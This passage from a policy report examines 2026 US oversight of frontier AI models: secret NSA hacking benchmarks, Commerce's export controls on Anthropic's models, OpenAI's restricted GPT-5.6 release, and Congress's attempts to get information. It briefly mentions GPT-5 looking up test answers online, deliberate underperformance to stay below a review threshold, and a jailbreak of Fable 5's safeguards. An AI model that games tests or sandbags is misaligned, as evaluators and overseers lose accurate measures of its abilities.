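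People who want more regulation and people who want less have both criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that favours enforceable rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's policies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both. Thierer's prediction is hard to check because the framework is secret.

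### Should the tests be secret?

Agencies have good reasons to keep at least part of a hacking test secret. A realistic test may contain unrepaired flaws or working exploits, which an attacker could copy. A foreign government could also learn from the test which abilities American officials fear most and how well they can measure them.

Models can also do well on a public test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. CAISI reviewed records of models attempting the public Cybench exercises and found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task by looking up the answer online. Evaluators can cut off a model's internet access, but they cannot easily remove answers it learned in training.

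The GLM-5.2 evaluation suggests how much prior exposure to a test's answers might raise a model's score. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75%, close to GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The tests measure different skills, so prior exposure may explain only part of why the gap is wider on PortBench. Still, an official who saw only the public result would have thought the two models were nearly equal.

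Developers normally want a high test score to advertise, but one hoping to avoid a month's delay would want a score just below the threshold for government review. If the developer knew the tasks, it could train the model to fail them while keeping most of its other hacking ability. Secret tasks make this cheating much harder.

The argument against secrecy is that nobody outside government can tell whether the test works. Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public gets no chance to comment on the criteria. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria, the reasons for any decision or the names of the trusted partners. A company rejected as a partner would struggle to show that officials had treated it unfairly.

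Mistakes in a test are also easier to find when its designers publish how it works. AISI disclosed that a misconfigured router had let AI agents skip part of its Zero Energy range, so outside experts could account for that when reading the results. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar fault, developers, most members of Congress and outside scientists may never hear of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then judges models by it, with no outside expert to catch errors.

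A secret test can also become too easy, as public ones have. The order tells officials to develop and maintain the benchmark, but outsiders cannot check whether they maintain it. If the threshold stayed at its August level, most new frontier models might soon pass it, and designation would no longer help officials decide which ones need attention.

Keeping the tasks secret but publishing the method could settle much of this disagreement. CAISI has not released PortBench's tasks, but it has published a description of the test and the scores of the models it compared. The NSA could similarly disclose what kinds of ability its benchmark covers, when officials last revised it and how many models have passed, without giving attackers anything useful. Publishing the exact threshold is harder to justify, because it would help a developer trying to stay just below it. Members of Congress with access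 to classified information could check the threshold instead.

### Where the testing should sit

Near the end of the June hearing, Seth Magaziner asked the witnesses which agency should vet new models, regardless of whether vetting was voluntary or mandatory. He understood that the order made the Treasury the main agency. This was only partly right, since the Treasury helps design the tests but the NSA's director decides which models are covered. He had also heard of draft legislation that would choose Commerce, and he recalled McCaul saying the day before that Congress had created CISA for this sort of work.

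Only Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum answered. He said that testing needs expertise within government and praised the expertise CAISI had built, but he did not say that CAISI should be in charge. Magaziner then moved on to what else the government should do. No one at the hearing compared the four agencies.

| Agency | Expertise | Secrecy | Independence | Accountability to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
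| Treasury | Knows the banks; little experience of testing AI models | Can publish, but handles sensitive reports of flaws | Led by a close adviser to the president | Financial Services Committee |
| NSA | Strong in both attack and defence | Most work is classified | May want to keep flaws for its own spying | Armed Services and Intelligence Committees, often in closed sessions |
| Commerce, through CAISI | Evaluates AI models full time, with a small budget | Can publish, but had stopped by November 2026 | Staff report informally to the White House | Science Committee |
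| CISA | Knows infrastructure owners and the flaws attackers use; short of staff | Regularly publishes warnings | Exists to get flaws repaired | Homeland Security Committee, including the subcommittee |

The Treasury has the weakest claim to run the tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, but Amazon went to him with concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, and companies and infrastructure operators regard him as a "sober actor", according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Their trust may help him persuade a bank to share information about a flaw, but it doesn't help anyone measure a model. The Treasury could also lose this advantage when he leaves, because it depends on him personally.

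The NSA has the strongest technical case for testing models. Its staff break into foreign networks, so they can judge whether a model's attack would work against a defended target. They also already have secure computers for classified tests. But a model that finds unknown flaws is also valuable for spying, as Guariglia warned at the hearing. The order does not require the agency to disclose what a developer's model finds during the 30 days.

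Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argues that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reports. CAISI fits this description best on paper, but it has little money, no permanent head and no law to protect it from the White House. Choosing it would achieve little unless Congress also strengthened it. CISA could turn test results into advice for a water utility or a hospital better than the others could. But it has lost about a third of its workforce, and a new testing laboratory would compete for staff with its efforts to get flaws repaired.

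CAISI should probably run most of the tests, with the NSA contributing classified tasks and CISA receiving the results early enough to warn infrastructure owners. This would separate the people who measure a model from those who might want to use it for spying. As another check on the NSA, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests. These centres take no money from the models' developers and already have secure facilities. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, also sponsors their work, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the NSA.

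The administration seems to be moving the other way. In October the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Intelligence officials now have a leading role in both the tests and broader AI policy.

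In Britain, a civilian institute, AISI, runs the tests and publishes many of the results. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, helped review the design of the Zero Energy range, so AISI could use secret expertise without making the whole test secret. AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget. It can be open more easily because it is a research body and, unlike the NSA, does not designate models. Its report on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. CAISI had stopped publishing by then, so members of Congress had to rely on Britain for a government's public assessment of an American model.

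## How the government has restricted releases without a licensing law

In the June order, the president said he was not creating a mandatory licence for new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic withdrew both. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of its new model because White House officials had asked it to. Congress had not passed a law requiring either company to get approval.

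### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters that passed questions about hacking and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its invitation-only programme for organisations that use its models to find and repair flaws. About 200 firms, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, had access to Mythos through the programme that month, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

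Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

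The dispute with Anthropic overlapped with the talks about OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Is already showing GPT-5.6 to officials |
| 12 June | Receives the Commerce letter and withdraws both models | |
| 24 June | | Chief executive Sam Altman discusses GPT-5.6 with Lutnick |
| 26 June | May offer Mythos 5 to listed organisations | Releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners |
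| 30 June | Announces that Commerce has lifted the controls | |
| 1 July | Restores access to Fable 5 | |
| 9 July | | Releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### How an export rule can reach a user in Ohio

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Before applying them to Anthropic, the bureau had used them in AI almost entirely for chips. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use against Anthropic unprecedented.

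The rules can apply even when nothing crosses a border, because the law treats a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Under the Commerce Department's theory, a German student in Ohio who typed a question into Fable 5 could have received an export to Germany. The student's American room-mate could still have used the model legally, but lost access too because Anthropic could not tell the two apart.

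Commerce could act within a day because it used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce can send such a letter without first publishing a draft rule or inviting comments. It had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

It is less clear whether using a model counts as an export. An engineer who can copy a model's weights has plainly received technology, but an ordinary customer only sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay, points out that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The bureau also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology itself.

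Commerce could answer that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. But according to the essay, the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. By analogy, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chat with Fable a deemed export.

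Rozenshtein also considers the theory that some of a model's answers might count as "technology," which the rules define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Those items could include hacking tools. This theory would support a control on dangerous answers, but to justify banning foreigners from the whole model, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers. Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

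Another weakness of the letter was that it applied the ban to the citizens of every foreign country, while the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover such use.

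Commerce therefore had a reasonable case for controlling the weights but a much weaker one for restricting ordinary use, the restriction that took Fable 5 off the market. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little time to settle the question.

### What the government said it had found

Officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence at first, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The model had found a few minor flaws that were already known.

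Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It said that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail it had left out of its first statement. The company then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

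If those results are right, Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. The results don't show whether the same trick could have unlocked something worse. Anthropic said it could not, because the filters deliberately block many harmless requests as a safety margin and the trick had only unblocked requests within that margin. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but the government published no evidence against it.

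Sacks described the danger differently, as the "operability of a cyber weapon". His strongest point was that the source, Amazon, had little reason to exaggerate a fault in Anthropic's product, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power.

Officials also gave more than one reason for acting. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes one who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were "hardened", which might take a few weeks. Repairing the filter would deal with Amazon's technique but would not harden government networks. Anthropic could not know which of the two problems had to be fixed before the lockdown would end.

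### What ended the restriction

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stayed in the background to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the company had made "significant progress". He allowed it to offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to let its own foreign employees use the model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first. This order makes sense if officials worried mainly about who could use that model.

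Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming work more often. The 99% figure does not measure how well the classifier would stop other techniques.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reported this fairly, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when the department acted on 12 June.

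Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, lend staff and computing power for government tests, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He never said publicly whether the new classifier alone would have been enough. He also reserved the right to change the licence terms or the list of approved organisations at any time.

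Anthropic proposed a scale to make the next dispute easier to judge. It would score jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. Anthropic said Amazon's technique would score close to zero for added ability. The company was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. An official who used it would at least have to say which of the four scores justified a withdrawal. Because developers are writing the scale, it would need outside checking.

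### OpenAI's limited release

The government slowed the release of GPT-5.6 without a legal order. Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the science adviser's, asked OpenAI to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability.

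The comparison was reasonable for at least one skill. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reported that the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. The model did not carry out a complete attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself, and OpenAI rated it below the company's "Critical" threshold.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each customer and that OpenAI had not expected this. OpenAI's own announcement was less specific, saying that the company had told the government about the partners' participation. OpenAI also objected that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, including cyber defenders, and said it should not become the long-term default.

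Mitchell reported that CAISI then ran more tests and that OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. According to Fortune (2026), Altman discussed the release with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and told CNBC there had been a "collaborative back and forth". OpenAI said it had received the government's go-ahead before it released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, telling Mitchell that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

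The official was right about the June order. But OpenAI was negotiating while the best models of its main competitor, Anthropic, were off the market. Officials had just shown what they could do to a company that refused, which gave their request to OpenAI more weight. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it benefits from good relations with the government and had been showing officials the model since before Anthropic's withdrawal.

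The limited release lasted only 13 days, too short for defenders to repair many systems. So most of the benefit must have come from whatever OpenAI changed as a result of the tests and talks, and neither side has published a list of those changes.

### The supply chain designation

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 27 February, the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and ordered military contractors not to do business with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

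A supply chain designation normally protects the government from a supplier whose products an enemy might sabotage or use for spying. It doesn't stop a company from releasing a model, but it can seriously hurt its business. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business.

Hegseth used two laws, and each led to a different court (Anthropic, 2026, appeal brief). Anthropic challenged his use of the first, a defence procurement law, before a federal judge in California. The second, a federal procurement law, lets a company go straight to the appeals court in Washington within 60 days (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

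The California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the first designation in March. The Washington court declined in April to pause the second, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm" during the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In August Lin struck down the first designation as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's views on AI safety, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Lin also blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

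On 25 September the Washington court upheld the second designation by two votes to one, disagreeing with the other court in the dispute about the government's motive. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and said Hegseth could reasonably fear that an overly restricted model would shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

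Anthropic has asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

This litigation isn't about Claude's hacking ability, but it affects how people interpret the export restriction. After the Commerce letter, Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. His remark gives critics a reason to suspect that the restriction was revenge, but it doesn't show that Lutnick shared his motive. Commerce also lifted its restriction within three weeks, while the Pentagon kept its own.

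### The White House Accord

On 29 September, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made with the president. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports the first firm deadlines. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

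The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they have standards to be checked against. The auditors can use that time to learn how a company works, but a company could choose an auditor without knowing what skills the job will need. Outside auditors could still help with a problem from the June disputes. If one had already examined Fable 5's safeguards, Lutnick would have had an opinion from someone other than Anthropic, its business partner or a government official.

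The Accord is voluntary, so a company that signed it could in principle withdraw, though it would face the same informal pressure as a company that did not join the June order's testing process.

### Is this a licence?

People with very different politics have concluded that the government has created a licensing system, at least in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued on 26 June that the order had really created an "involuntary" approval system and that both restrictions proved it. The legal publication Lawfare wrote of a "de facto" licensing system in October. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion from the combined effect of several steps, none of which it considers a licence by itself. It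 warns that a president could secretly give one political party's committee early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. The case is hypothetical, but unpublished rules would make such favouritism hard to discover.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, written before the Anthropic restriction, predicted that companies would cooperate mainly because they would benefit. Large developers could become "trusted partners" and help write rules that kept smaller competitors out. The article also predicted that courts would quickly stop a compulsory system with no plausible legal basis. The administration then found a law that offered at least a plausible basis, applied it to one company and withdrew the order before the courts had much time to act. The article correctly emphasised executive discretion but underestimated how soon officials would resort to compulsion.

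The administration's defenders consider the action a legitimate use of emergency powers. Officials had a report from a credible company about a model that anyone could use, and by their account they first asked for a voluntary fix. Waiting for Congress would have taken months or years. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass said the department had safeguarded security while keeping America the leader in AI. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. The defence is weakest in explaining why models with some of the same abilities stayed on sale. If Amazon's examples were dangerous enough to justify withdrawing Fable 5, officials should have explained why GPT-5.5 could remain available.

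Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a procedure. A law could require Commerce to give reasons and let a company reply within days, while preserving the department's power to act fast. Large developers may favor such a law out of self-interest, since they can afford to comply more easily than start-ups can. That is a reason to write the law carefully, but it doesn't make secret letters a better alternative.

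Others oppose any mandatory vetting before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued in May that later administrations would use a regulatory checkpoint as a political tool. It preferred voluntary tests by CAISI a few weeks before release. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) warned that limits on releases could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. The June restrictions support the institute's fear of political misuse, because nobody outside government could check how officials chose their target.

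Voluntary tests would not have prevented the Fable dispute. According to Anthropic, the American government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Amazon's researchers still found a weakness. People will find some weakness in almost any model after its release, so the government needs a rule for deciding which weaknesses are serious enough to justify withdrawing a model, whether or not it also vets models beforehand.

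"De facto licence" is a fair description of GPT-5.6's release, because OpenAI waited for what was effectively government approval. Anthropic's case is closer to a product recall, because it released Fable 5 without permission and the government removed it afterwards. These two cases in one month give a careful developer good reason to ask for the government's consent before releasing a new frontier model, though they don't prove that every such model needs it.

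### What part the hearings played

The subcommittee's June hearing, at which Seth Magaziner argued for government vetting of new models, took place eight days before the Commerce letter, but the known facts suggest that it did not encourage the restriction. Sacks and Anthropic both traced the restriction to Amazon's report, and Axios' source said GPT-5.6's abilities were the reason for the request to OpenAI. None of them mentioned a hearing.

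Anthropic also said it had worked with the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury and Commerce departments, and national security agencies while the government developed the June order. It named no congressional committee, though it had shown Mythos to House members in May.

After the May briefing, a committee aide said that federal agencies urgently needed the best American models. In June, Lutnick let some agencies have Mythos 5 before the public got Fable 5 back. No official has connected that decision to the briefing, and the agencies had their own reasons to want the model. Closed briefings may still have had some influence that does not appear in the public record.

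There is better evidence that the order influenced Congress than that Congress influenced the order. The order took up much of the June hearing, and four members of Congress (2026) had to ask Lutnick for his legal and factual basis six days after he had acted. The clearest contribution from Congress was the House's January vote on a remote access bill, which Rozenshtein used as evidence that existing export law might not cover people who merely use a model. The vote did not stop Lutnick from sending the letter.

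The Center for American Progress urged Congress to hold hearings on both restrictions after its August break, but the subcommittee's witness list for 10 December includes nobody from Commerce, Anthropic or OpenAI.

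## How Congress finds out what the executive branch is doing

Officials finished the voluntary framework for reviewing new AI models at the end of July 2026 and explained it to the companies they expected to use it. Members of Congress have mostly had to ask about it in letters, which officials can legally ignore.

### The letters of 2026

On 13 May, before the framework existed, 35 House members from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, about the thousands of software flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The letter, published by Representative Latta's office (2026), cites Anthropic's figure that more than 99% of those flaws were still unpatched in April. The members asked Cairncross to plan for a surge in vulnerability reports, identify the software that most other systems depend on, and help infrastructure owners install patches. They also wanted rules on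 which findings to keep private, a voluntary framework giving vetted defenders early access to models, a process for detecting sudden jumps in models' abilities, and a list of legal obstacles that Congress could remove. They requested a staff briefing within 30 days and a written reply within 45.

The president's order, signed three weeks later, included a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports and a framework on early access. The letter may have had no influence on it, because the White House had been planning such a system since April. The members had wanted CISA to lead the work on vulnerabilities, but the president chose the Treasury. They had also asked for prompt briefings to Congress whenever a model gained an ability that affected national security. Their deadline for the first staff briefing was 12 June, the day the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

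On 24 June, DiMolfetta reported that Delia Ramirez planned to ask how export controls would affect agencies' access to advanced models. Two days later, the Commerce Department let some agencies use Mythos 5, but that did not settle what would happen to those agencies in the next dispute.

Republicans have written too. Ted Budd, a North Carolina senator, supported the June order and praised the NSA's expertise, but he objected to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June, he asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible and singled out its work on Chinese models. CAISI published two assessments of Chinese models in July, before it stopped publishing altogether.

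The most detailed questions came from five Democratic senators on 3 August, the day the White House announced that the framework was complete. Their letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026), has nine questions for six senior officials. The senators asked what standards and laws officials use to restrict a model, which agencies decide, whether outside experts can help with the tests, how a company can contest a decision, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an ability that makes a model too dangerous. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Allowing an annex made it harder for officials to refuse the whole request because part of the answer was secret.

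One of the five was Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The head of the NSA had briefed him on Mythos, but he still had to write a letter to ask who decides whether a model stays on the market.

On 5 August, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questions about oversight of unreleased models, several of which had got into other organisations' systems (Senator Banks's office, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). Indiana's other Republican senator, Todd Young, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on 24 September to ask for formal talks between the National Security Council, AI developers and cyber experts about the threats from AI, according to Gold's *Republican presses White House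 for more AI oversight* (2026). Officials could learn more from such talks without telling Congress anything.

Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, asked for records in an October letter about the industry's influence on the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that a May draft from Cairncross's office required a 60-day government evaluation, then 75 days of testing with selected users, and let the government block a model. They said the process became voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, and that the testing period then shrank from 90 days to 30 after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI took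 their concerns to the president.

Warren and Blumenthal asked for the drafts, the records of meetings and messages with companies, and both the questions and replies from a 31-question survey that Cairncross's office had reportedly sent to the industry. They also asked what abilities the tests measure, which benchmarks officials use and what happens when a model fails. They set a deadline of 19 October.

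On 13 October, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wrote to Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* lists their requests: faster work on safety standards, enough money and expertise for CAISI, and more independent testing, including at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Congress decides how much money CAISI gets, so the senators can vote on that funding themselves.

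It is unclear how many of these letters received a reply. The deadline for the August letter passed in early September, but Warren and Blumenthal were still asking about the tests a month later, so any earlier answer was probably private or incomplete. *Senators urge White House action as AI cyber threats escalate* (Miller, 2026) reports that on 20 November senators again warned the administration that AI threats were catching up with the country's defences.

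### Sixty pages, none released

The clearest refusal on record to release the framework was to Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against the concentration of presidential power. It requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration is choosing which companies may release products and which customers may have them, without oversight from Congress. The White House, however, says companies make their own decisions about releases.

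The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the nonprofit narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in early November that the administration had still declined to produce the key documents. In a letter of 30 October, Cairncross's office said it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would not release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog post about the letter, describes some of the records. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The office also has a draft, dated 24 May, of the executive order, so at least one of the drafts that Warren and Blumenthal requested exists.

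The office cited three exemptions for the framework, which cover classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged internal documents such as advice given before a decision. These exemptions do not obviously apply. An official had described the framework as unclassified in August, and the exemption for internal advice suits a draft better than a finished policy that officials have shown to companies. Part of the framework may describe the classified tests, but the law normally requires an agency to release any material it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.

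A court could still order the release of some pages. Whatever it decides, the Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. The Justice Department has long read this as protecting only committees and their chairs, and it treats other members much like the public. The senators and representatives who wrote in 2026 included some senior members, but they apparently wrote for themselves and not for their committees. On the department's reading, the administration had little more obligation to give them information than to give it to Protect Democracy.

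More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what the framework's secrecy leaves unknown, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Congress because members get much of their public information about American models from Britain's AISI, and such a restriction could cut it off.

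Officials can argue that publishing the framework would reveal how they protect the models during a review. Although this is a reason to keep some details from the public, it only weakly supports withholding the document from a committee that can read it in private.

### Tools with more force than a letter

Congress has five stronger ways to get information, listed here roughly in order of force.

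| Tool | Who can use it | Usual time | How the executive can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified briefing | Committees ask, and the agency usually decides whom to brief | Days or weeks | Delay, admit few members or leave things out |
| Reporting duty in law | Both houses, with the president's signature | Months to pass, then often 90 to 180 days | Report late, vaguely or only in a classified annex |
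| GAO audit | Committee leaders of either party, or a law | Often about a year | Slow down access to records, or close off foreign intelligence work |
| Condition on funding | Appropriations committees draft it, then both houses and the president must agree | Usually once a year | Threaten a veto, read the condition narrowly or use other money |
| Subpoena | Usually the chair of a full committee | Days to issue, sometimes years to enforce | Claim privilege and decline to prosecute |

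If the White House agreed, the subcommittee could see the framework in a classified briefing within a week. Members of Congress don't need a security clearance, although their staff do. But members may not repeat classified details in public or check them with outside experts, so they may be unable to use what they learn. The law also requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees fully informed, but the Homeland Security Committee has no equivalent right to hear from the NSA.

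A reporting duty gives members of Congress information they might not know to ask for. Congress could require the NSA's director to report every three months how many models the agency had designated, how long each review took and when CISA received the results. The annual defence bill would be a natural place for this requirement because it passes almost every year and presidents rarely veto it. The duty would also outlast the members who wrote it, which is useful on a subcommittee whose leaders change often.

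GAO's auditors can examine agencies' records themselves, and GAO can sue an agency that refuses. GAO gives a ranking member's request the same priority as a chair's, so Thompson or Ramirez could have asked for an audit without Republican support. An audit could compare what the government learned from early access with what CISA told water companies. Its findings about particular models would be out of date by the time it was published, but its findings about how agencies share information would stay current longer. The president can keep GAO from examining activities designated as foreign intelligence, which might include some of the NSA's role. GAO can recommend changes but can't require them.

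Congress can also withhold funding until an agency provides information. For example, an appropriations law could hold back part of the National Cyber Director's budget until the office gives the framework to named committees. Few officials would risk their budget to keep a seven-page document from Congress, but the White House might threaten to veto the bill, and Congress often passes spending bills late.

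Congress can have similar leverage when a law is about to expire. According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), Congress had until 30 September, unless it extended the deadline, to renew legal protections that the government says its new clearinghouse needs. These are probably the protections that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share information about cyber threats. A committee could ask to see the clearinghouse's terms before agreeing to renew the protections. Short renewals would give Congress this chance more often than a ten-year renewal would.

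Congress can issue a subpoena without a new law or the president's signature. Andrew Garbarino could subpoena the framework, but he would be confronting a president of his own party, which may explain why members have relied on letters. The president would have a stronger claim of executive privilege over the May draft, which may reveal advice he received, than over the final text.

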